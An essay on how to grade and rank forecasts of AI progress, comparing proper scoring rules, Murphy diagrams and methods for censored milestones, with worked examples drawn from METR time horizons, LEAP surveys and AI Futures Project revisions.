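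A stronger objection is that rules such as the RPS and CRPS don't always reward probability near the outcome. Du shows that the CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecaster gave that value no probability. Suppose AI progress could stall, stay on trend or explode. One forecaster gives 50% to a stall and 50% to an explosion. Another gives 25% to the trend continuing and 75% to an explosion. If progress stays on trend, the first forecaster gets an RPS of 0.50 and the second gets 0.56. Lower scores are better, so the first ranks higher despite having ruled out what happened. Under the log score, the second ranks higher, with 1.39 against infinity.

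The result is less absurd if the forecasts are for someone who only needs to know whether progress will pass certain levels. The person who expected a stall or an explosion gave 50% to progress beating a stall, which was too low, and 50% to an explosion, which was too high. The other person was right that progress would beat a stall but gave 75% to an explosion. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an explosion would have been better off with the 50% forecast.

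The CRPS also depends on the scale. For a point forecast, it equals the size of the error, so forecasts of 2 and 7 hours for an outcome of 4 hours swap places, as before, when the grader switches from hours to doublings. In Du's example, one forecast has the better CRPS for wind speed, but the other can have the better CRPS for wind power, which is proportional to the cube of the speed and so contains the same information. A change of scale never alters the difference between two log scores.

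The best argument for rewarding near misses in AI forecasts is that the outcomes themselves are so uncertain. METR's intervals for recent models often run from about half the estimate to double it. If the outcome Ada and Ben forecast was measured at 17 hours, the true horizon could easily have been 15. Ben gave the bin containing 15 hours a probability of 80%, and Ada gave it 10%. A small measurement error would therefore turn Ada's narrow win on the log score into a large loss. This is less of a problem for forecasts that use narrow bins or a continuous distribution, because they usually give neighbouring values similar probabilities.

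### Patton's result

Since all these rules reward honesty, we might expect them to agree once there are enough outcomes. Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that they do under three conditions:

1. One forecaster knows everything the other knows, and something useful besides. In other words, their information is nested.
2. Neither has to estimate the numbers in their model from limited data.
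3. Both models are correctly specified, so each forecast follows properly from what its maker knows.

The better-informed forecaster could always have copied the other's forecast. Under a proper rule, forecasting what all of their information implies scores at least as well on average as any other forecast, including the copy. The better-informed forecaster therefore wins on average under every proper rule, so any one of these rules is enough to identify that forecaster.

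If any of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule. Patton proves versions of this for forecasts of averages, quantiles and whole distributions. In one example, only the condition about nested information fails. In each period, a quantity moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, plus random noise with a variance of 1. In 5% of periods, a crisis also lowers it by 5. One forecaster knows the direction of the regular movement in advance, and another knows when a crisis is coming. Each uses this knowledge perfectly to forecast the average outcome.

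If the penalty is the squared error, the crisis forecaster wins narrowly. The average penalty is 2 for the crisis forecaster, who can't foresee the regular movement, and 2.19 for the other. But squared error is only one of many penalties under which the best forecast is the average. Patton uses a family of them:

$$L(y, \hat{y}) = \frac{2}{a^2}\left(e^{ay} - e^{a\hat{y}}\right) - \frac{2}{a}e^{a\hat{y}}(y - \hat{y})$$

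Here *ŷ* is the forecast and *y* the outcome. As *a* approaches zero, the penalty becomes squared error. The penalty is heavier for errors at low values when *a* is negative, and for errors at high values when *a* is positive. The crisis forecaster's average penalty is a third lower than the other's with *a* = −1, but about a fifth higher with *a* = 1. More data won't resolve this disagreement, because these are already averages over an unlimited number of periods.

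Two people who forecast AI can likewise each know things the other doesn't. One might follow companies' release schedules closely and predict small movements in benchmark scores. The other might pay more attention to chip supply or export controls and foresee the rare year in which progress slows sharply.

AI forecasts usually fail the other two conditions as well. Forecasters must estimate growth rates from a few years of data, and METR's doubling time for time horizons depends heavily on where the trend starts. Changes in that figure also suggest that a constant doubling time is the wrong model. The condition about information comes closest to holding when one person forecasts later than another. People who answered the AI Digest survey after OpenAI announced o3 had all the public news that earlier respondents had. But their median forecast for FrontierMath was still too high, so they can't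 all have drawn the right conclusions from that news.

Patton found reversals in real data too, comparing forecasts of American inflation from 1982 to 2016. Professional forecasters did slightly better than a survey of consumers on squared error, but consumers did better under penalties that put enough extra weight on high values. The order of two individual professionals also depended on the penalty, while another pair stayed in the same order under every penalty Patton tried. So people who rank imperfect forecasters need to check whether the ranking changes with the penalty.

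Patton's theorem is about long-run averages, and the AI Digest survey had only eleven questions. In a sample that small, even perfect forecasters would sometimes swap ranks.

### Which errors cost most

The rules agree more often when two forecasters err in the same direction. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and two people forecast 50% and 30%. Every proper rule gives the 50% forecast an average penalty no higher than that of the 30% forecast. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this property order-sensitivity and explain that it nearly always holds when the forecast is a single number. The rules can disagree when the truth lies between the forecasts, as with 50% and 72%. Changing the scale can then also reverse which forecast is closer to the truth.

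Machete worked out which way each rule leans when two forecasts are equally far from the truth on opposite sides. Suppose the true probability is 80%:

| Average result | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.170 | Tie |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.545 | 70% |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 0.814 | 0.817 | 90% |

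The spherical score, another proper rule, divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. When two forecasts are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions, the log score generally ranks the more cautious one higher, while the spherical score ranks the more confident one higher.

The difference is small here, since a forecast of 88% would tie with 70% on the log score. It is much larger near certainty. If the true probability is 95%, forecasts of 90% and 99.9% are about equally good on the Brier score, with 99.9% slightly ahead. On the log score, the 90% forecast has an average penalty of 0.22 and the 99.9% forecast 0.35, because the event fails to happen one time in twenty on average, and each failure gives the 99.9% forecast a penalty of 6.9.

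The Brier and log scores also differ in how they separate forecasts of unlikely events. If something happens that one person gave 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) therefore calls the choice of rule a value judgement. A grader who uses the log score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different claims rather than nearly the same, as they are under the Brier score. For the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, where one expert's 1% and another's 0.1% could justify very different policies, the log score seems the better choice, although a single surprise can then outweigh a forecaster's whole record.

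Du compares two forecasts of a quantity that have the right centre but the wrong uncertainty. Suppose the ideal forecast of a time horizon is 20 hours, with an 80% interval from 10 to 40. One forecast's interval is twice as wide in doublings, from 5 to 80 hours, and the other's is half as wide, from about 14 to 28. The wider forecast does better on the log score, by 0.7 bits on average, but the narrower one does better on the CRPS measured in doublings, and they tie on the spherical score. A grader who is mainly worried about overconfidence should therefore not rely on the CRPS alone. Du warns that the example doesn't show how each rule behaves in general, and Machete finds that the CRPS is neutral between forecasts whose errors are equal and opposite.

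### Breaking a score into decisions

Instead of picking one rule, a grader can look at the parts from which all of them are made. Suppose an agency can pay *C* for a precaution that prevents a loss of *L* if a dangerous event happens. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the event is above *C*/*L*. If it costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, for example, this threshold is 10%. For a threshold θ, the elementary score of a forecast *p* is

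$$S_\theta(p,y) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } p > \theta \quad \text{(needless precaution)} \\ 1-\theta & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } p \le \theta \quad \text{(missed event)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the cost of relying on the forecast instead of knowing the future, as a share of the loss. It is also a proper rule, but not a strictly proper one, because changing a forecast from 40% to 60% makes no difference to someone whose threshold is 10%.

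*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out the known result that every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of elementary scores, one for each probability threshold, and proves similar results for forecasts of averages and quantiles. The rules differ only in their weights. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score gives threshold θ a weight of 1/(θ(1−θ)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%, so near-certain forecasts matter much more on the log score than on the Brier score.

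A Murphy diagram plots a forecaster's average elementary score at each threshold. It is named after Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who distinguished a forecast's quality from its value. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster scores at least as well under every proper rule, which is called forecast dominance.

Suppose Lena and Tom each forecast four events, and only the first two happen.

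| | Event 1 (yes) | Event 2 (yes) | Event 3 (no) | Event 4 (no) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.36 |
| Tom | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.092 | 0.27 |

Lena wins on the Brier score by a hair, and Tom wins clearly on the log score. These are their average elementary scores at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|
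| 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0 |

Tom's curve is lower from 5% to 30% and from 70% to 95%, and Lena's is lower from 30% to 60%. The curves are equal everywhere else. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so Lena's advantage in the middle slightly outweighs Tom's on either side. The log score gives more weight to the extremes, where Tom does better.

When curves cross like this, the better forecaster depends on the decision the reader faces. Tom is more useful to someone who would take a precaution at a 10% risk, because his forecasts would have led to one needless precaution and Lena's to two. For someone who acts only when an event is more likely than not, Lena is the better guide. She made no mistakes at that threshold, while Tom's forecasts would have led them to prepare needlessly for event 4.

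A single outcome can change how two curves compare. If event 4 had happened, Tom would have dominated Lena. To gauge this uncertainty, Ehm and colleagues draw 95% confidence bands around the difference between two curves. They repeated the comparison of professionals and consumers on American inflation, using data up to 2014, and found that the curves crossed, with consumers ahead at high thresholds. But the bands included zero at every threshold, so the data don't establish that either group was better at any of them.

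One forecast does sometimes dominate another. Ehm and colleagues compared professional forecasters' probabilities of an American recession with those of a simple interest-rate model over 186 quarters. The professionals' curve was lower at every threshold, though the bands around the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. The professionals could use news from within the quarter that the model lacked, so this case is closer to the nested information in Patton's theorem.

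Even small groups of forecasters can rarely be ranked completely. Ehm and colleagues built an artificial set of ten forecasters and 21 world events to resemble a public forecasting survey. In only three of the 45 pairs did one forecaster dominate the other, meaning that it scored at least as well under every proper rule. In the other 42 pairs, each forecaster scored better than the other under some proper rule. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proposes a weaker, local form of dominance for some forecasts whose curves cross.

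Checking real forecasts for dominance is easy because the curves can change order only at a limited number of points. For yes/no events, a grader needs to compare the scores only at the probabilities the two forecasters stated and just below them. If both forecasters are calibrated, the grader can instead compare their ROC curves, a familiar tool that plots the share of events caught against the share of false alarms. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) explains that dominance on a Murphy diagram is then equivalent to dominance on a ROC curve, and that the two kinds of curves cross the same number of times.

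Murphy diagrams also work for quantile forecasts of quantities, where the threshold is a level of the quantity, such as a 16-hour horizon. For an 80th-percentile forecast, the penalty is 0.8 if the outcome passes the threshold but the forecast doesn't, and 0.2 in the reverse case. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows that the same method can partly grade forecasts of an event's date before the event happens, using threshold dates that have already passed.

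The method doesn't extend to probabilities over three or more categories, because no simple one-parameter family generates all the proper rules for them. A grader can still split ordered bins into yes/no questions. Ben then dominates Ada on whether the horizon would pass 4 hours, and Ada dominates Ben on whether it would pass 16 hours. Ada does better only at thresholds between 15% and 20%, while Ben does better at all thresholds from 30% to 95%. If the people using the forecasts care equally about the two questions and could have any threshold, Ben was more useful.

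### Choosing a rule and reporting the result

The grader should choose the rule before seeing any outcomes. A grader who waits can choose a rule that makes either Ada or Ben the winner, and even an honest grader may find reasons to like the rule that favours a friend. Fissler and Ziegel recommend telling the forecasters the rule as well. Patton goes further and says that asking for "the average" or "the median" isn't enough, because people with imperfect models can do better by fitting them to the penalty they will face. A forecaster who knows that errors about fast progress will be penalized most can put more effort into getting fast progress right. This isn't dishonest, because an imperfect model can't be right everywhere and the forecaster is using the rule to decide where accuracy matters most.

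Where the forecasts inform a known decision, the rule should reflect its costs. An office that must decide whether to have safeguards ready at a 10% risk can use the elementary score at 10%. More often the costs are only roughly known, and then the grader can spread the weight over a range of thresholds. The CRPS has a version for this:

$$\text{wCRPS} = \int w(x)\left( F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\} \right)^2 dx$$

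A safety agency might give levels above 16 hours a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1. Such weights can change which forecast scores best. Patton simulated daily returns from a stock market in which large losses were more common than large gains. One forecast assumed a symmetrical bell curve, and the other used the previous 100 days' returns. The bell curve scored better with equal weights, but the forecast based on past returns scored better when most of the weight was on losses.

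The weights must depend on the level of the quantity being forecast, not on how the year turned out. If a grader counts only the years in which AI surged, forecasters score best by predicting a surge every year.

If the amount of harm from each kind of error is unknown, Machete suggests asking which kind would do more. For the risk of drought in the United Kingdom, he recommends the log score, because underestimating a rare drought could leave water companies unprepared. For extreme inflation, he recommends the spherical score, because overestimating the risk could cause panic buying. Most warnings about dangerous AI capabilities seem closer to the drought example, though a false alarm that led a government to halt useful research would also be harmful.

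When no single decision matters most, the log score is a reasonable main rule for yes/no questions and fine-grained distributions. For coarse bins and noisy measurements, the RPS or CRPS is safer, on a scale the grader fixes in advance. Some tournaments score people relative to other forecasters on the same questions. This helps when not everyone answers every question, but the tournaments still have to choose an underlying rule.

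Whichever scoring rule the grader uses as the main one, they should also calculate scores under at least one other and publish the individual forecasts so that readers can apply rules of their own. Averaging the scores from several rules into one grade is a poor substitute because it would hide disagreements between them. Patton points out that a forecaster can be best under one rule and worst under another.

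A grader who chose the log score in advance could report that Tom beat Lena, 0.27 to 0.36. The grader should also report that Lena led by 0.002 on the Brier score, and that Tom's forecasts were better for people who act when the risk reaches 5% to 30%, while Lena's were better for people who act at 30% to 60%. The report should also include the fact that Tom would have been ahead or level at every threshold if event 4 had turned out differently.

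## Ranking forecasts of events that have not happened yet

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but most of the milestones AI forecasters argue about haven't happened yet. A grader knows only that their dates are later than today. Statisticians call such dates right-censored, and a forecast graded before its milestone happens is a censored forecast. Such forecasts can be graded, but the obvious methods favour forecasters who expect milestones too early.

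### Five forecasters and an assembly line

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* tests grading methods on invented forecasters whose true ranking is known. The forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. Each product's life has three stretches of random length, averaging 3, 2 and 1 months.

| Forecaster | What they know | CRPS | Log score | Linear score |
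|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowInfoLucy | Only the overall pattern | 1.374 | 2.275 | −0.122 |
| ModInfoMuli | Length of the first stretch | 0.949 | 1.858 | −0.186 |
| HighInfoHannah | Length of the first two | 0.495 | 0.992 | −0.502 |
| PessimisticPenny | Same as Hannah, but thinks the last stretch is half as long as it is | 0.576 | 1.290 | −0.670 |
| OptimisticOmar | Same as Hannah, but thinks the last stretch is three times as long | 1.001 | 1.429 | −0.251 |

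Lower is better in every column. Hannah should come first, because nobody knows more and she makes no mistakes. She has the best CRPS and log score, but Penny has a better linear score.

The linear score simply rewards a forecaster with the probability density they gave to the actual date. It isn't proper, and a short calculation shows why. The last stretch, *z*, has density *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>. A forecaster who thinks it runs at *r* times its true rate gives it density *re*<sup>−*rz*</sup>, and earns on average

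$$\int_0^\infty e^{-z} \, r e^{-rz} \, dz = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

That is 1/2 for Hannah (*r* = 1), 2/3 for Penny (*r* = 2) and 1/4 for Omar (*r* = 1/3), which matches the table except for random variation and the minus sign. The reward keeps rising with *r*, so a forecaster does best by predicting that every product will fail the moment its second stretch ends. Under the log score, the average penalty is *r* − ln *r*, which is lowest when the forecast is correct (*r* = 1).

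Proper scores can also mislead if the grader applies them too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If the grader applies the ordinary CRPS to those and ignores the rest, Penny beats Hannah by 0.237 to 0.315. The products that have failed by then are mostly the short-lived ones, so the person who expected short lives looks best. The same problem affects a method from survival analysis that scores failed products on the whole forecast and surviving ones only up to the cut-off.

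The remedy is to treat "later than the cut-off" as a single outcome and to ignore how each forecaster spread probability beyond it. If τ is the cut-off, *t* the actual date, *F*(*s*) the forecast probability that the event happens by date *s*, and *f* the forecast density, the adapted scores are

$$\text{CRPS}_\tau = \int_0^{\tau} \left( F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{t \le s\} \right)^2 ds$$

$$\text{Log}_\tau = \begin{cases} -\ln f(t) & \text{if } t < \tau \\ -\ln\left(1 - F(\tau)\right) & \text{if } t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

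Hannah now comes first on both scores, whether the cut-off is 6 months or 12.

The cut-off still matters for forecasters lower in the ranking. On the adapted CRPS, Omar beats Muli at 6 months (0.380 to 0.440) but loses at 12 (0.943 to 0.920). Omar knows when the second stretch will end and doesn't expect failures before then. This helps him at 6 months, but by 12 his exaggeration of the last stretch hurts his score. On the adapted log score, he stays ahead of Muli at both cut-offs. A grader should therefore fix the cut-off in advance or publish the ranking at several cut-offs.

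Forecasters who publish only an average date can't be graded this way. Two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to the cut-off and still have different averages, because the averages also depend on the probabilities for later dates. A median doesn't have this problem, because any median beyond the cut-off counts as "later". The method also works for events that may never happen, which makes it useful for the more exotic AI milestones.

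### Two forecasts of one milestone

Suppose that at the start of 2026 Fay and Gus each forecast when some AI milestone will arrive.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gus | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

These are their penalties on the adapted log score, using years instead of exact dates:

| Graded at the end of | Result so far | Fay | Gus |
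|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Not yet | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2026 | Arrived in 2026 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| 2027 | Not yet | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 2027 | Arrived in 2027 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| 2028 | Not yet | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| 2028 | Arrived in 2028 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Gus leads for as long as nothing happens. If the milestone arrives in 2027, Fay overtakes him at once.

Suppose Fay's probabilities are exactly right. Her expected penalty at the end of 2026 is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22, or 0.50, and Gus's is 0.64, so the score favours her on average, as a proper score must. But there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by then, which would leave her behind Gus even though she is the better forecaster. This wouldn't matter with 10,000 products, because the actual average penalties would be close to the expected ones.

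The size of Gus's lead is more informative than the fact that he leads. He gave a 95% chance to no arrival in 2026 and Fay gave 80%, so a year without one favours him by a factor of only 1.19. An arrival in 2026 would have favoured Fay by a factor of 4. Comparing only their medians would leave them tied at this stage, because Fay's (the end of 2027) and Gus's (in 2029) are both past the cut-off.

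### Why early reviews find forecasters too cautious

A forecast that something will happen this year can be proved right as soon as it happens, but a forecast that it won't happen can be proved right only when the year ends. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of happening this year, and ten will happen, five of them by the end of June. At that point the other fifteen are still unsettled. If the grader counts only the settled questions, every event given 50% has happened, so the forecaster looks much too cautious. Counting the other fifteen as failures makes the forecaster look much too bold.

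Ajeya Cotra's review on Planned Obsolescence (13 August 2026) candidly assesses forecasts Cotra made in mid-January. Cotra had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Of the likelier tasks, AI had solved the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad and could play Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old. It could probably make a simple visual novel, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Nobody could find a documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party, though one of the two AI models that helped with the scoring suggested that this had probably happened. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only the mathematics paper, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

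Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The number of milestones reached supports this less than it seems to. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by the review in mid-August. If a task that AI hasn't yet managed has the same chance of being achieved each week, an 80% chance for the whole period means 62% by then, and a 20% chance means 13%. On that assumption, Cotra's probabilities imply 3.7 successes, and the actual number was about four, including the mathematics paper. If the weekly chance instead rises steadily from zero as models improve, the expected number falls to 2.6 and AI does look ahead of schedule, but we can't be confident of that from ten related tasks.

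Cotra also calls the Pokémon prediction "falsified", which is odd for an event given an 80% chance. Cotra was more careful in drawing conclusions, and didn't mechanically raise the probabilities of more extreme milestones. One reason was that the ten tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### A median nearly reached in eighteen days

The bias is stronger for questions about records, because a record can only rise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, as a monthly survey of 339 experts. In LEAP's eighth wave, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, Claude Mythos Preview raised the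 record from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes.

That was already higher than the public's median forecast. Measured in doublings, growth had also reached 89% of what the median expert expected by December. We can learn as early as May that a year-end forecast was too low, but we have to wait until the year ends to learn that one was too high.

However, an unchanged record doesn't mean that progress has stopped. In August the entry for Mythos Preview was still the latest on METR's page, and METR had no figures for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A grader that month would have seen a record just below the experts' median and might have judged their forecast accurate.

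By late November they were clearly too low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on the 20th. Faisal reports from it that the length of task the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If the week-long tasks they now manage mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours on METR's curve with β = 1. Naam provides another estimate by comparing 80% horizons inferred from a capabilities index with those for real work inside companies. The inferred horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 times and 41 times the real-work figures of 16 minutes and 9 minutes.

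So the 80% horizon is now roughly 6 to 10 hours, two to three times the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters for the end of the year. This range is inferred rather than measured directly, but even its low end is far above both medians. If the horizon is over eight hours, AI has also passed a mark that the median expert expected it to reach in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. Naam's doubts about whether the horizon reflects real research don't change the grade, because the question was about the benchmark.

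### A proof that doesn't count yet

Sometimes "yes" is the answer that takes longer to arrive. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5% by 2030.

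On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Two months later, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Neither settles the LEAP question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For a solution that AI only assisted, the test is whether five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have happened without it.

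Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed the two-year wait and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, since a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away influenced those figures most. A different company found a solution about twenty months after his remark.

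Mayland will therefore get an excellent score for predicting that AI wouldn't do by 2027 what it did in 2026. The 2030 question is still open. A solution published by the end of 2028 could qualify in time, but the only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, was awarded seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay would put the Navier–Stokes award in 2033. If the Clay Institute makes the award in time, Mayland's 40% gets a Brier penalty of 0.36 and the median expert's 20.4% gets 0.63. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, and the median expert scores better because of the delay in the award.

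The score has to follow the question as written, because some forecasters base their probabilities on a careful reading of the rules. But anyone using the ranking to judge who understood AI's progress in mathematics should also record the date of the proof. Another question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal but no two-year wait. It also requires the AI to have worked independently, which could rule out a proof produced jointly with Alpöge. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median of December 2035.

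### When a panel's opinion is the outcome

Some questions may never have an agreed answer. LEAP's question about AGI will resolve "yes" if more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists. This gives the grader something to check, but the forecast is now partly about the panel. If *p* is the forecaster's probability that the thing is real, *s* the chance that the panel recognises it when it is, and *e* the chance that the panel announces it when it isn't, the right answer to the question is

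$$P(\text{panel says yes}) = ps + (1-p)e$$

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal works through a case with *p* = 23%, *s* = 90% and *e* = 20%. The forecaster's answer is then 36%, well above the 23% they actually believe. If the panel is wrong only 10% of the time in either direction, the answer is still 28%.

The error in titotal's title concerned a different LEAP question. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The report mistakenly presented this predicted vote share as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and a footnote wrongly described it as a probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

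A forecast of what share of a panel will choose an outcome is weak evidence of how likely the forecaster thinks that outcome is. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if they are certain those people will be wrong. Suppose someone else gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Under squared error, which LEAP uses to score the question, their best answer is the mean of the shares they expect, which is 36% rather than 23%. Under absolute error, their best answer is the median, 20%.

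Many respondents probably didn't do any of this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but nobody can tell which question each person was answering.

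The institute asked about votes partly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question with no outcome to score. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also argued that a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what colleagues will say. But titotal replied that a 50% forecast of the panel's verdict might come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. It would be better to also ask forecasters for their own probability of the scenario, but score only their forecast about the panel. Karger also objected that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal conceded that this was fair.

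### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is for questions whose answers nobody can ever check, such as how much a law reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. The grader divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median answer and gets a better score the closer they come. If people in both groups expect the others to reason carefully, the best way to predict the other group's answer is to try to work out the true one.

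That argument fails for someone who thinks the others are wrong. A forecaster who believes a risk is 30%, but expects the other group's median to be 5%, should answer 5% to score best. If the median is 5%, answering 30% would add a squared-error penalty of 0.0625. If both groups share a mistake, everyone still scores well. Reciprocal scoring can therefore encourage effort and expose careless answers, but it can't identify a lone forecaster who was right, often the person a ranking is meant to find.

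One safeguard is to ask separately for the forecaster's own belief. Another is to include questions that will resolve within a year or two, and check whether forecasters who predict the other group well also predict events well. For a date forecast that is merely pending, the adapted scores are better because they use what has happened so far.

### Which version of a date to score

Attentive forecasters revise their forecasts, and they shouldn't get to choose afterwards which version counts. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance for nine months and then 70% for the last three, while a rival says 50% throughout. The milestone arrives at the end of the year. If only the final forecasts count, the first person wins on the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.09 to 0.25. If every day counts equally, the first person averages 0.50 and the rival wins with 0.25. Averaging over time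 is fairer, since a reader who relied on the first person's forecast in March had only the 20% figure. Someone who just wants to know whose view to trust now can compare the latest forecasts, but they should be from the same date.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times:

| Update | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 |
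| 2 April 2026 | The same median moves to mid 2028 |
| 16 August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | All the authors think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The milestone changes partway down. The superhuman AI researcher is a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Placing the first and last dates on one line would mix forecasts of two different milestones, though both have clearly moved closer.

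The reasons for a revision matter too. In April, the AI Futures Project cited new measurements, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a new judgement about what the milestone requires, which measurements alone could not settle. At a doubling every four months, it brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

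Forecasters also judge their old forecasts by their current opinions. An earlier model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger system than the Automated Coder, was December 2028. Eli Lifland had chosen 2030 instead, and in August he told the AI Futures Project's readers that 2030 now looked more accurate. By November, with no superhuman coder yet built, he expected an even more capable system in 2027, which makes the model's date look better than his own.

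### When revisions count against a forecaster

A forecaster who expects to be more confident next month should be more confident today. In symbols, if *P*<sub>0</sub> is today's probability for a fixed claim and *P*<sub>1</sub> is next month's,

$$P_0 = E[P_1]$$

Forecasters can revise their probabilities by large amounts, but the direction of the revisions shouldn't be predictable on average. If someone's probability for the same claim keeps rising, and the evidence behind each rise was available beforehand, they weren't using all the available information.

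A forecaster's median date can move later without any mistake on her part. Fay gave a 50% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive in 2026, her probability falls to 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. If it does, the probability rises to 100%. The average is 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 100%, which is 50%, as it should be. But if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2026, which is the more likely case, her median moves from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028 just because a year has passed. Graders should therefore test for drift using probabilities for a fixed deadline. Even then, counting rises and falls isn't enough, since many small falls can properly balance one large rise.

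The AI Futures group's three revisions in 2026 all went the other way, toward earlier dates. The passage of time can't explain that, so the group must have been learning that progress was faster than it thought, or correcting earlier mistakes. Three revisions are too few to prove a habit. The April update's subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", is also a reminder that the group had previously moved its dates later.

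The largest revision came in November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues said that would put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and called it very unexpected. Zvi thought much of the updating after the report was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months.

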